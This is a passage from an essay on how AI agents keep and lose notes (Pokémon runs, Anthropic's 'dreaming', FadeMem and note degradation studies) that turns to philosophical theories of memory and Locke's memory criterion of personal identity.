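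This comparison doesn't establish that Fable 5 won the badges because it kept fewer notes. Fable 5 is a much more capable model and would probably have played better than Sonnet 3.7 even with the same notes. A better test would be to give Fable 5 the 413 files Sonnet 3.7 kept, or to give Sonnet 3.7 the nine Fable 5 kept. Fable 5's notes also may not all have been good. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded on the next attempt. It then recorded the new timing as a rule to follow after three failures, although one success is weak evidence that the timing mattered.

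A second experiment gives better evidence that choosing well matters, because it compares each model with itself. Claude answered a series of questions from a database, learned the correct answer after each one, and could then write a note to help with later questions. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 did much better with a memory folder than without, but lost most of that gain when Anthropic told them to record only their failures. A rule about what to forget can therefore make an agent perform much worse if its author doesn't know what the agent will need.

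### Dreaming

Claude can also write a note that is wrong from the start, and it will trust that note in later sessions. Anthropic's remedy is "dreaming", in which a model compares old transcripts with the notes while the agent is idle, corrects mistakes and writes new notes. The name comes from an analogy with sleep, when the human hippocampus replays recent experiences and the cortex gradually absorbs some of them. Anthropic's workshop *Agents that remember* (2026) taught developers to use dreaming with their own agents.

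In one Pokémon run, Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier road. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark but recorded it on the east side. On leaving the building, it noted that Mt. Moon was behind it, walked the wrong way and fell off the ledge. It did this three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on the same folder. Claude checked the note against the transcript, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, it crossed the cave and reached the city.

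This is only one mistake in one game, but it shows how a single bad note can hold an agent back even when the transcript contains the information it needs. The method would not help if our user had changed her diet without telling the assistant, because the transcripts would contain nothing to correct the old note.

Dreaming can also produce longer digests. Anthropic had Claude build a wiki, a set of linked pages, from about 350,000 internal documents of a software company. Using only the wiki to answer 25 questions, Claude met 13 per cent of the grading criteria after two sessions of dreaming and 48 per cent after 128. It met 53 per cent by searching the original documents and 61 per cent by using both. So the wiki helped Claude find its way around the originals but was not a good substitute for them. A wiki helped more on 24 questions about company mergers, over half of which required combining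 several documents. Claude scored 87 per cent on these with a wiki and 73 per cent with search alone.

One wiki was larger than the documents it was based on, at 203 kilobytes compared with 115. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the experiments, compares it to the map in another Borges story, which is as large as the empire it depicts. In another test, several agents recorded the terms of different contracts in one shared table and overwrote each other's entries. A briefing based on the table included only 41 of 57 required facts. Coverage improved when each contract had its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted word for word.

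### Notes that fade

A minority of engineers have tried to build forgetting into agents' memory. According to a survey of 435 papers cited in Bronsdon's *The State of Agent Memory* (2026), researchers focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than on discarding it.

FadeMem, which Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, designed, gives each note a strength that declines with age:

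strength = initial strength × exp(−λ × t^β)

Here t is the note's age in days, λ sets the speed of decay, and β is 0.8 for notes in a long-term layer and 1.2 for those in a short-term layer. λ is 0.1 for a note of no importance and lower for more important notes. When λ is 0.1, a note loses half its strength in 11.25 days in the long-term layer and in 5.02 days in the short-term layer. After 30 days, it has 22 per cent of its strength left in the long-term layer and 0.3 per cent in the short-term layer. Using a note strengthens it again. FadeMem deletes notes that become too weak or go unused for too long.

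A note's importance depends on how recent it is, how often the agent has used it and how relevant it is to recent conversation. None of these measures how bad it would be to forget the note. If the user doesn't discuss food for a few months, the agent might lose a note that she eats fish, which would be a nuisance, or a note that she has a nut allergy, which could be dangerous.

Wei and colleagues tested FadeMem on 30 simulated days of conversation. It retained 82.1 per cent of critical facts, such as users' preferences and constraints, while using 55 per cent of the storage. Mem0, an existing memory system, retained 78.4 per cent with no reduction in storage. FadeMem still lost nearly one critical fact in five. When a new note contradicted an old one, it chose the right way to deal with the conflict only 66.2 per cent of the time.

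It is also unclear how much the fading contributed, because Wei and colleagues don't describe a test in which they switched off only the fading. On questions that required combining several facts from a different set of long conversations, FadeMem scored 29.43 and Mem0 28.37. FadeMem's score fell to 13.63 without the component that merges related notes, to 19.45 without the division into two layers and to 22.88 without the handling of conflicts.

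Rusu and colleagues tested forgetting separately. Their rule scores each entry by how recently and how often the system has used it, how old it is and how many links it has, then deletes the lowest-scoring entries. It removed 9.8 per cent of the store's 27,021 entries. The share of correct answers fell from 30.0 to 28.4 per cent, which is not a significant change. The agent evidently didn't need most of what it lost, but it was already getting 70 per cent of its answers wrong, so the result is weak evidence about what can safely be deleted.

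A memory store can also let memories fade gradually instead of deleting them. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the formula R = e^(−t/S), where R is retention, t is time and S is the strength of the memory. As R falls, the system stores the numbers in the memory's embedding with less precision, going from 32 bits each to 8, then 4, then 2. With 2 bits, each number can take only four values, so the embedding is a cruder guide to what the memory is about. This gradual loss of access resembles ordinary human forgetting more than deletion does.

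### Notes that get worse with every revision

Agents can also damage their notes by trying to improve them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without any memory. The model then went through the puzzles repeatedly, with the correct solutions available, and revised its written lessons after each one. With these lessons, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100 to about 54 per cent. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when the model wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once.

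Some decline was likely because the puzzles were ones the model had already solved, and a few of those successes may have been luck. But luck would not explain why lessons written in one go did no harm. The researchers also repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles, including some that the model solved only occasionally. Average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without memory and 38.5 per cent after ten rounds of revision.

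To find out which part of the process did the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory:

| What the model did at each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its existing notes | 43.2 |
| Only added notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted notes but did not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only added notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
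| Kept the raw records and wrote no notes | 76.6 |

Letting the model delete notes as well as add them raised accuracy by 14 points, so some forgetting helped. Rewriting notes worked less well than either approach. Zhang and colleagues found that models group experiences that don't belong together, draw lessons that fit only the cases they have seen, and drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. In our example, "eats fish when travelling" might become "eats fish" and, a few revisions later, "not vegetarian", even though each version is a plausible summary of the one before.

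More capable models also have this problem. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory. With full control of its own memory, it peaked at 80 per cent, then fell to 68 after 400 steps. Under the same conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 per cent without memory to 58, then fell to 48, still above its score without memory.

Dreaming also involves rewriting notes, yet in Anthropic's results the wiki got better over 128 sessions. The results may differ because the notes were about different things. A model can easily check a statement about a contract or a building's location against a document or transcript, but it can't easily check a general lesson about how to solve puzzles, even when it has the solutions. In both cases the agents did well to keep the original records.

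### Forgetting in function or only in name

Like human forgetting in Anderson and Schooler's account, FadeMem uses how recently and how often a note was used to estimate how likely the agent is to need it. TEPA helps an agent adapt to change, as forgetting helped the mice find the platform in its new place, but it also keeps the old information.

FadeMem resembles human forgetting less closely in the details. Wei and colleagues present its formula as consistent with Ebbinghaus's curve, but Ebbinghaus's results fit a power function, on which the proportional rate of loss after 30 days is a thirtieth of the rate after one day. In FadeMem's long-term layer, the rate after 30 days is about half the rate after one day. In the short-term layer it is roughly double, so old notes there fade proportionally faster than new ones. FadeMem also has no counterpart to retrieval-induced forgetting, since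 using one note doesn't make related ones harder to find.

Agents' notes lose detail with repeated revision, and Zhang and colleagues compare this to how people's memories become more general as they retell them. This unplanned loss may be the most humanlike kind of forgetting in these systems. A person who has told a story many times may have no other version left, but an agent can go back to the transcript if someone has kept it.

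This raises a difficulty for the idea that forgetting makes an identity human. If any forgetting of the right shape were enough, an engineer could make an agent's identity more humanlike by changing β, which is hard to believe. A defender could reply that what matters is why people forget. In the account Nair and Reddy describe, a person's sense of self helps to determine which memories stay accessible. FadeMem, TEPA and the other systems select notes to drop using dates, counts, links and contradictions, so they would drop the same notes whatever the agent took itself to be.

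## Whether an agent that retrieves a record remembers

Suppose the travel assistant did write a note in September saying that its user eats fish when travelling. In October it reads the note and reminds her of what she said. A friend who reminded her without a note would be remembering the conversation. Whether the assistant remembers the conversation or merely reads about it depends on what remembering is, and philosophers disagree about that.

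### A trace left by the experience

The causal theory of memory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out in "Remembering" (1966), has dominated the debate for decades. On their account, a person remembers an event if they observed it when it happened, they now represent it accurately within certain limits, and the original experience left a memory trace, a lasting state that helps to produce the present representation.

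A representation can be a painting as well as a mental image or a statement. In Martin and Deutscher's best-known example, a painter sets out to paint an imaginary farmyard, and his parents recognize the painting as an accurate picture of a farm he saw once as a child. The painter thinks he made the scene up, but Martin and Deutscher say he is remembering, because nothing else could plausibly explain the likeness. If they are right, people can remember without knowing it, and an AI system's denial that it remembers something would do little to settle whether it does.

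The causal link is meant to rule out descriptions that match the past only by luck. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, describe a man called Roger who attends a magic show, loses all memory of his past in an accident and afterwards invents stories about it. One of them happens to match the show in every detail. Roger saw the show and now describes it correctly, but he is not remembering it.

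Some causal links between an experience and a later account of it are of the wrong kind for remembering. In Martin and Deutscher's example, Kent tells his friend Gray about an accident he was in. A blow to the head then destroys Kent's memory of that period, so Gray tells him the story. In time Kent forgets that anyone told him, and seems to remember the accident. His original experience helped cause what he now says, since Gray heard about the accident from him, but most philosophers agree that Kent has only relearned what happened.

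*Extended and Constructive Remembering* (Sutton and Windhorst, 2009) explains how Martin and Deutscher exclude such cases. They allow a prompt, but the trace must contribute something when the prompt comes. The trace must also be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered. This requires only that the trace have at least as many features as there are details the person can relate, so it need not be a picture in the head. Someone who can say that the car was a green Ford needs a trace in which something corresponds to the colour and something to the make.

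The location of the trace doesn't determine whether someone remembers. Martin and Deutscher imagine a student who burns chemical formulas into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during an examination. The whole causal chain stays inside his body, but he doesn't remember what the chemistry book said. They also imagine creatures that each receive a metal box from a factory at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. The creatures never ask the box questions. While connected to it, they remember as people do, and Martin and Deutscher accept that this is memory. So an AI agent's use of files outside the model doesn't by itself show that the agent isn't remembering.

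Sutton and Windhorst's main worry is that if people always construct the past when they remember it, there may be no clear way to say how accurate a memory has to be. A further problem is that other people's reports can improve a memory. A witness sees a car crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. Someone she trusts tells her it was green, and from then on she remembers it as green. On the causal theory, only the mistaken version has the right history. A causal theorist could reply that the witness remembers the crash and merely knows the colour. That is reasonable as long as the two can be separated, but a witness who pictures a green car may not know where each part of the picture came from.

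### Remembering as a kind of imagining

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian draws a more radical conclusion from such cases. *Naturalism and Simulationism in the Philosophy of Memory*, by Andonovski and Michaelian, states the 2016 version of his simulation theory. In this version, a person remembers an episode if and only if the person now has a representation of it, and a properly functioning "episodic construction system" produced that representation while aiming to represent an episode from the person's own past. The system, which people also use to imagine the future, functions properly if it tends to produce accurate representations. Most memories may well draw on traces of the original event, but the theory doesn't require this.

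Andonovski and Michaelian cite three kinds of evidence. Remembering and imagining seem to rely on the same parts of the brain, and some patients with amnesia have trouble with both. Memories also change after the event, for example to include what other people say about it. And experimenters have led people to "remember" whole events that never happened, such as getting lost in a shopping mall as a child.

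Andonovski, Sutton and McCarroll recount in *Eliminating Episodic Memory?* that K.C., the patient with no episodic memories, could not imagine possible future events either. In healthy people, remembering past events and imagining future ones both engage a set of brain regions called the default mode network. But this network is also active when people attend to sensations from inside their bodies or process word meanings, so it may not be dedicated to constructing events. Some people with damage to the hippocampus can still imagine spatially coherent scenes even though their episodic memory is poor. In rodents, researchers have isolated groups of neurons that encode features of a particular learning experience and shown that later retrieval depends on them. Andonovski and colleagues tentatively suggest that the brain has processes dedicated to preserving traces of individual events.

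The case that remembering is constructive is much stronger than the case against memory traces. Even if one system builds both memories and fantasies, a memory, unlike a fantasy, might still need a link to a past event.

McCarroll (2020), in *Remembering the Personal Past*, objects that the simulation theory can't explain forgetting. If a representation can be built entirely from photographs and other people's stories, anyone with a good family album could always remember. The theory also can't easily explain why adults recall almost nothing from before the age of about two to four, however many stories they have heard about those years. McCarroll also gives the example of Salvador Dalí, who claimed to remember being in the womb.

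A simulationist could answer that an album is no use until someone opens it, and that people count as having forgotten in the meantime. But then Frise's man, who watches footage of what he was doing a year ago and still can't recall it, would start remembering as soon as he formed an accurate picture of the scene in the right way. Michaelian has since accepted an even stranger consequence. He no longer requires that the event come from the person's own past, so in principle a woman can remember her grandparents' experiences in the Second World War.

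Sarah Robins has raised a different objection, based on misremembering, such as falsely recalling "sleep" after reading a list of words like "bed" and "rest". Robins argues that this error depends on having retained something from the list, since a person who had retained nothing would have no reason to come up with "sleep" rather than "table". A simulationist can say that even a reliable system sometimes makes mistakes, but that doesn't explain why the mistake is "sleep" in particular. The obvious explanation is a trace of the list. The objection shows that a theory of memory has to explain errors as well as successes, and that this is hard to do without traces, though it doesn't prove that every memory needs one.

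### Shared traces and traces without content

Some causal theorists try to accommodate construction by changing what a trace is. On the distributed view, each experience adjusts the connections in a network that also stores many others, rather than leaving a separate record, and similar events leave overlapping patterns. In *Remembering and relearning*, Álvarez gives the example of a pattern combining colleagues, talks, coffee and dinner, which can help a person remember both a conference and a summer school. This overlap makes it easy to see why details would move from one memory to another.

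The event that such a memory comes from is harder to identify. A defender could require that the remembered event be at least one of the sources of the trace, but Álvarez objects that no one can pick out the influence of a single experience in a distributed trace. This objection is stronger for brains than for artificial networks, because researchers can train a second model without a particular text and see whether its output differs. The test isn't perfect, since, as Martin and Deutscher pointed out, a cause can be at work even if something else would have produced the same result. But it gives a clear meaning to the question of whether one experience made a difference.

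The philosopher Markus Werning takes the opposite approach. As Álvarez describes his view, each event leaves its own trace, but the trace, a sequence of neural firing in the hippocampus, contains almost no information. During recall, it interacts with general knowledge stored elsewhere in the brain, and this interaction gives the memory its content. A minimal trace is a little like a knot in a handkerchief, which means nothing to a stranger but reminds its owner of an errand.

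Werning also holds that understanding a vivid report can be a vicarious experience of the event. Álvarez points out that Kent could then form a new trace while listening to Gray, and later use it to remember the accident. In Álvarez's view, Werning's theory, the simulation theory and the distributed view give no reason except intuition to deny that people can remember what they have relearned.

There is still a practical reason for the distinction. If Gray misheard the story, Kent will repeat the mistake, so his agreement with Gray won't confirm anything. A witness who kept her own trace of the accident might be wrong, but she would be a second source. A word for what she can do and Kent can't would be useful even if scientists found that both used the same brain processes.

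### Three cases

These philosophers were writing about people, so applying their theories to machines takes some interpretation. The theories' verdicts differ most in specific cases.

The first case is Llama 3.1 70B's recital of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The few words in the prompt supply very little of what follows, so most of the text must come from the weights, which must contain enough structure to distinguish it from other texts. If training counts as observing the text, the causal theory implies that the model remembers it. The distributed view fits even better, since its advocates took the idea from artificial neural networks. But the model represents the text and not an occasion of reading it, like someone who can recite a poem but doesn't know when they learned it. This is not episodic memory, so it fails the simulation theory's condition, which requires the system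 to aim at a past episode. It also fails Werning's condition, because training leaves no separate trace of a single reading.

In the second case, the assistant searches the September transcript and repeats the user's words exactly. On the causal theory, this is like feeling the marks on one's palm, because the transcript supplies everything in the answer. The answer isn't a construction either, and the transcript is neither distributed nor minimal. The assistant is therefore not remembering on any of the four theories.

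The causal theory's implications become stranger if the user asks during the same conversation in which she mentioned fish. During a conversation, software usually keeps the keys and values that the model computed when it first processed each token. These numbers result from the user's remark and help produce the answer, so they might qualify as a trace. If the software discards them and feeds the transcript in again, the model computes practically the same numbers from the text. A causal theorist may have to say that the model remembers in the first case and relearns in the second, although its internal states and its answer are the same. Michaelian and Robins acknowledge that remembering and relearning can produce exactly similar representations and differ only in their history. That history usually affects what else a person can recall, but it has no such effect here, which is a reason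 to doubt that the distinction matters much for a model.

In the third case, the assistant reads its own note, "eats fish when travelling", and describes the September conversation. A human diarist who reads such a line may remember more, such as the restaurant she was thinking of or the rain outside. Sutton and Windhorst describe a version of Kent's story in which the accident begins to come back to him as he repeats what Gray told him, and he is then remembering. Nothing more can come back to the assistant from its weights, because they have not changed since before September. Any further detail must come from another record or from a guess.

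The result would be different if the company had trained the model further on its conversations with this user. The weights might then retain something of the September exchange that the model could produce only when prompted with the note, much as it could complete more of *Beloved* when given a longer opening. Producing it would be a fairly good candidate for remembering on the causal theory.

The assistant as it is could more easily count as remembering under the simulation theory. Its note is sparse, so it has to construct an account of the conversation by combining the note with general knowledge. If it does this reliably, and if its software counts as an episodic construction system, it remembers, even if it didn't write the note. It may not be reliable enough, though. Chauvet (2024), in *Memory GAPS*, gave a small model, Mistral 7B, a list of 48 words and later in the chat asked for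 the first word, the second and so on. It answered none of 60 such questions correctly, and in one run it named only fruits, apparently from its general knowledge. Newer models are far better at recalling lists, but an agent that has only a short note about a conversation could still fill the gaps in this way.

Werning's theory seems to fit the third case only in part. A brief note combines with general knowledge much as a minimal trace does, but the note has content of its own, which Werning's traces lack. Anyone who reads English can learn from it that the user eats fish.

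| Theory | Recites a novel from its training | Repeats a transcript exactly | Describes a conversation from its own note | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal theory | Yes, it remembers the text, if training counts as observing | No | No, if the note supplies everything it knows about the event | A trace of the experience contributes more than the prompt |
| Simulation theory | No | No | Yes, if its accounts are usually accurate | A reliable system constructs a past episode |
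| Distributed traces | Yes, it remembers the text, but perhaps no single reading | No | No | The experience changed a network shared with other memories |
| Minimal traces | No | No | No | A trace of one event, without content, guides the construction |

### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "The Extended Mind" (1998) provides the best reply on the assistant's behalf. Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically.

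How well an agent fits this description depends on its habits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered without reading its memory files, like an Otto who often leaves his notebook at home. Sonnet 5 usually read them, so it fits better. An agent whose software loads its notes automatically comes closer still to the creatures with metal boxes, because it never has to request them.

Sutton and Windhorst mention the philosopher Robert Rupert's objection that this argument uses "memory" too loosely. Psychologists have found specific features of human memory, such as retrieval-induced forgetting, that a man with a notebook is unlikely to share. The objection is strong against the claim that Otto's memory works like Inga's, but weaker against the claim that he has a memory at all, because Martin and Deutscher seem right that memory need not work the way it does in human beings.

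The more important limitation is that Otto's notebook contains only a fact, which helps him find the museum but doesn't let him recall an earlier visit. At most, then, the comparison shows that the assistant's note is part of its semantic memory. The assistant knows that its user eats fish when travelling, as a person might know that they visited the CN Tower as a child because their parents told them. To that extent the note is more than a diary, but the assistant has no episodic memory of the conversation the note is about.

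Sutton and Windhorst give an example in which an outside source helps to bring back an experience. An elderly couple are trying to name a musical they saw on their honeymoon some fifty years before. One recalls that John Hanson was in it, which leads the other to the title, *Desert Song*, and the first then recognizes it. Each spouse draws on their own memory as well as the other's words. The assistant and its note don't work together in this way, because only the note has kept anything from September.

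### Whether there was an experience to remember

Martin and Deutscher hold that a person remembers an event only if they observed it. The assistant observed the conversation in a thin sense, because the model processed the user's words and responded to them. If observing requires conscious experience, whether the assistant can remember the conversation depends on whether language models are conscious, which no theory of memory can settle.

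The simulation theory avoids this problem because it doesn't require that anyone experienced the event. The drawback is that an assistant could then remember its user's childhood from her description of it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that an episodic memory includes information about how it relates to the past event, such as that the event caused it. An agent can write a note that says "the user told me this on 14 September", but it could write the same words about a conversation that never took place, so the note is poor evidence that the agent grasps any such connection. Lacking a feeling of having been there wouldn't prove that the agent isn't remembering, either. R.B. accurately recalled scenes from his life for months without feeling that they were his, and it would be odd to say that he remembered nothing.

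In *Elements of Episodic Memory*, Boyle and Blomkvist recommend the more cautious term "event memory", which covers explicit memories that combine several details of a past event but may lack a story, a sense of pastness or an awareness of oneself as the one remembering. AI researchers use "episodic memory" for many kinds of software, while researchers who study animals often say "episodic-like memory" because they don't know whether animals relive the past. Readers might wrongly conclude from this difference that there is better evidence of episodic memory in software than in animals. The transcript, and perhaps the note, would give the assistant something like event memory, and we can say this without deciding whether it relives September.

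### Exact playback

Boyle and Blomkvist also distinguish systems that preserve the past from systems that construct it. SOAR, an older software architecture, stores copies of its working memory, including what it sensed and what it could do next. Given a partial description of a past state, it retrieves the whole state. SOAR doesn't select what to store, combine episodes or alter them after storing them, so Boyle and Blomkvist find that it shares few constructive features with human memory.

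The humanoid robot iCub is more like a person in this respect. In one experiment, it had to stack the tallest possible tower from blocks of various shapes, each of which it had encountered with only one other shape. It had to combine information from different episodes into a plan for a tower it had never seen. Psychologists give people a similar task when they ask them to imagine a scene with a place from one memory and a person from another. Some learning algorithms go further and replay stored episodes as though the goal had been different, or combine two relevant failures into a success. These methods still differ from human memory in many ways. For example, many replay algorithms choose what to replay by how surprising or useful it is, while joy, sadness and anger may also influence what people retain.

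Exact playback is the only one of the three cases that none of the theories counts as remembering, although people often call it perfect memory. It fails because the file supplies all the content and the agent only reads it out. A court stenographer can read back an hour of testimony without an error, but nobody would take this as a sign that she remembers any of it. Neither the causal theory nor simulationism rules out playback for being accurate. On the causal theory, a person with flawless traces would remember flawlessly, and a simulationist has no objection to a construction that happens to be right in every detail.

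The argument that a growing memory makes an AI system less humanlike relies on records of this kind, because they best fit the description "lossless". But they are also the least plausible candidates for the system's own memories. On the simulation theory, a short note that leaves out nearly everything about the conversation is a more plausible candidate.

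## Locke's memory criterion of identity under perfect recall

John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* sets out the best-known theory that ties identity to memory. On that theory, remembering everything would be a clear gain for a person or a machine.

### Persons and what they can answer for

Locke distinguishes a person from a man. A man is a living human body, and he remains the same man as long as the same life continues in it, as an oak remains the same oak while its matter changes. A person is "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same thinking thing at different times. In Locke's example, the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler, carrying the prince's memories. The result is the same person as the prince, but everyone else would take him for the same man as the cobbler.

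Locke held that consciousness makes someone the same person over time, and that identity reaches back exactly as far as consciousness does. If he were as conscious of having seen Noah's flood as of having seen the Thames overflow last winter, he could not doubt that he was the one who saw both. Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), complained that "consciousness" is the wrong word, since we are conscious only of the present and know our past actions by memory. Most later readers have taken Locke to mean memory.

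Locke calls "person" a "forensic term" because it is used to assign actions to those who should answer for them. He thinks the justice of all reward and punishment depends on personal identity. If Socrates asleep had thoughts that Socrates awake was never conscious of, punishing the waking Socrates for them would be like punishing a man for what his twin did.

Locke applies this criterion even to acts a man has permanently forgotten. He says that the man who did them is still the same man, but not the same person. He thinks the law supports this distinction, because it does not punish a sane man for what he did when mad. The law does punish people for what they did when drunk, whether or not they remember it, but Locke says this is because courts can't tell real forgetting from pretence. He expects that on the Day of Judgement "no one shall be made to answer for what he knows nothing of".

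A person therefore does not extend to actions whose memory has been erased, but it is less clear whether the same is true when the memory is only inaccessible. Locke writes that identity extends to any action whose idea someone *can* repeat with the same consciousness, which suggests that a memory counts as long as it could come back. But he also observes that people recover memories after twenty years, and says that if remembering and forgetting alternated regularly by day and night, there would be two persons. The day person's memories would still be stored at night, so in this case a temporary loss of access is enough to make two persons. The distinction matters because much of what people forget may only be inaccessible.

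### Pascal and the angels

In *Of Retention*, an earlier chapter of the *Essay*, Locke lists the defects of memory. It can lose an idea altogether, which is roughly erasure, or be too slow to produce it when someone needs it, which is roughly inaccessibility. All human beings are also limited to reviewing their ideas one after another.

Locke repeats a report that the mathematician Blaise Pascal forgot nothing he had done, read or thought since reaching the age of reason, until illness damaged his memory. He adds that even Pascal had to recall things one after another. Locke suggests that some angels may be able to keep all their past knowledge in view at once, "as in one picture", and thinks this would be "no small advantage" to a thinking man. Nietzsche expected a similar condition to leave a person unable to act.

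"Perfect recall" can thus mean either that a person could bring back any part of the past or that the whole of it is always in mind. Locke's criterion of identity needs only the first kind, which Pascal had. If people had the second kind, as the angels do, Locke says few would doubt that they had always been the same thinking substance. The doubt arises because forgetfulness keeps interrupting consciousness. He argues that these interruptions don't affect personal identity and never suggests that they contribute to it, so his account doesn't support the view that forgetting partly constitutes human identity.

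### The brave officer

Reid tried to show that Locke's theory contradicts itself. He imagined a boy whose schoolmaster flogs him for robbing an orchard. The boy grows up to be an officer and captures an enemy standard in his first campaign, and later in life he becomes a general. When he took the standard he remembered the flogging. As a general he remembers taking the standard but has "absolutely lost the consciousness of his flogging". It follows that:

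1. The officer remembers the flogging, so he is the same person as the boy.
2. The general remembers taking the standard, so he is the same person as the officer.
3. The general is therefore the same person as the boy.
4. But the general doesn't remember the flogging, so he is not the same person as the boy.

The third step relies on identity being transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Remembering isn't transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* explains that the argument depends on both halves of Locke's theory. The first two steps rely on memory being sufficient for identity, and the last relies on it being necessary.

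The last step also depends on the general having forgotten the flogging. If he remembers it, he is the boy by Locke's test as well as by the transitivity of identity, and the contradiction disappears. If a person has perfect recall, and so can remember at every moment everything they were conscious of before, then memory directly links any two moments of their life. These links are always transitive, so Locke's simple criterion is no longer open to this objection from Reid.

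A very good memory would not remove the contradiction. If the general remembers his whole boyhood except the afternoon of the flogging, then by Locke's criterion he is still not the person whom the schoolmaster flogged, although the officer was. Even people with HSAM have such gaps, so they are no better protected from the contradiction than anyone else.

The memory criterion can also avoid Reid's objection for people who forget. *Identity-Less Personal Past* (Vanbeveren-Lee, 2025) recounts Paul Grice's 1941 proposal that memory need only form a chain. On his view, the general and the boy are one person because the general remembers being the officer and the officer remembered being the boy. Pedro Galvão, in *Thomas Reid, "Da Memória"*, says that Reid did strictly refute Locke, and that this is why Locke's successors had to revise the theory.

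The chain of memories removes the contradiction but partly defeats Locke's purpose. It makes the general the same person as the boy, and so apparently answerable for a robbery he can't recall, whereas Locke wanted complete forgetting to end a person's accountability. Under perfect recall, nobody has to choose between the chain and Locke's original criterion, because no acts are forgotten.

### Sleep and other gaps

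Reid also pointed out that consciousness stops in sound sleep. Locke accepts that one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence, so Reid argued that if a person consists in consciousness, the person ends in sound sleep and can never return. A better memory would not solve this problem, because dreamless sleep contains nothing to remember.

Locke had already argued that a man who wakes and recalls the previous day is still the same person, just as he would be if he had changed his clothes, because the same consciousness joins the two days. Whether this argument is good enough depends on whether a person can exist with interruptions, not on how much he remembers. The same goes for an AI assistant. Between two messages from its user, the model may do no computing for that conversation at all, and a complete transcript doesn't change this. But if dreamless sleep doesn't end a person, it is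 hard to see why such a pause should end the assistant.

People also do and undergo things without being conscious of them. Reid knew who had given birth to him and nursed him, but he remembered neither event. A sleepwalker who breaks a window may never have been aware of it. Perfect recall keeps whatever entered consciousness, so it could recover much of a drunken evening but perhaps nothing of the sleepwalk. Without a memory of the act, the sleepwalker would still not be the person who broke the window on Locke's theory.

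### Butler's circle

A second old soldier might have heard about the capture of the standard so often that he now seems to remember doing it himself. His image may be as vivid and accurate as the general's, but only the general really remembers the event. The natural explanation is that the general is the person who took the standard, but this assumes the identity that memory was supposed to explain.

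Joseph Butler made this charge in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736). He held that being aware of one's identity over time "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute" that identity, just as knowledge presupposes truth and can't create it. The Locke scholar Michael Ayers notes that Leibniz had made much the same point earlier. Reid agreed with Butler. He thought that remembering an action is excellent evidence that one did it, and that Locke had confused the evidence with the fact.

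Locke saw no reason why a mind could not represent someone else's act as its own. He trusted that God, being good, would not let anyone suffer for another's deeds because of such a mistake. But if it is a mistake, then seeming to remember an act isn't enough to make a person the one who did it.

Perfect recall makes the circularity easier to see. Someone with perfect recall remembers everything they experienced, so we have to know which experiences were theirs before we can tell whether their recall is perfect. Adding the second soldier's memories to the general's would give the general more memories, but it would not make him more himself.

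Sydney Shoemaker answered by replacing memory with quasi-memory. A person quasi-remembers an experience if they seem to remember having it, somebody did have it, and that experience caused the apparent memory in the right kind of way. The definition doesn't require the person who quasi-remembers the experience to be the one who had it. In Derek Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane then seems to remember seeing a white church across the water in Venice, though she has never been to Italy. She quasi-remembers what Paul saw. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences. A follower of Locke can define personal identity using quasi-memory and some further conditions, without relying on the idea of the same person.

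Marya Schechtman objected in 1990 that memories can't be separated from their owners in this way. As Vanbeveren-Lee explains the objection, a memory includes a sense that the experience was one's own. If Jane has that sense about Venice, she is deluded, and if the sense is correct, it presupposes that she is the person who had the experience. The case of R.B., whose memories stayed accurate but did not feel like his, seems to count against this, though philosophers disagree about how to describe it. Jane also doesn't have to be deluded, because she knows about the operation and can reasonably take her impression as information about Paul's trip. Schechtman has since argued more broadly that continuity theories give memory an unrealistic and unsatisfying role.

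### Whether the circle comes back with the memory trace

Vanbeveren-Lee sees a deeper problem in the causal theory of memory that Locke's followers have adopted. Vanbeveren-Lee argues that a memory trace must connect the same person at two times, since otherwise it would not connect anyone to their own past. Defining identity by such memories is therefore circular. It remains circular even if the trace is spread over a network or the memory only roughly resembles the experience.

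Vanbeveren-Lee proposes the most recent form of the simulation theory of memory as a remedy. On this theory, remembering an event requires neither a causal link to it nor that it belong to one's own past. Memory defined this way doesn't presuppose identity, so it can be used to define identity without circularity.

This is right about Martin and Deutscher's own version, which requires that the rememberer's own past experience helped produce the present memory. But a trace can also link one person's experience to another person's impression, as with Paul and Jane, and nobody concludes that Jane is Paul. Vanbeveren-Lee accepts that in such cases the link doesn't entail identity. A follower of Locke could therefore keep the trace and drop the requirement that the experience be the rememberer's own. He would still have to say which causes are of the right kind. If he answers "those that run through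 the same brain", his theory will no longer be purely psychological, but it won't be circular.

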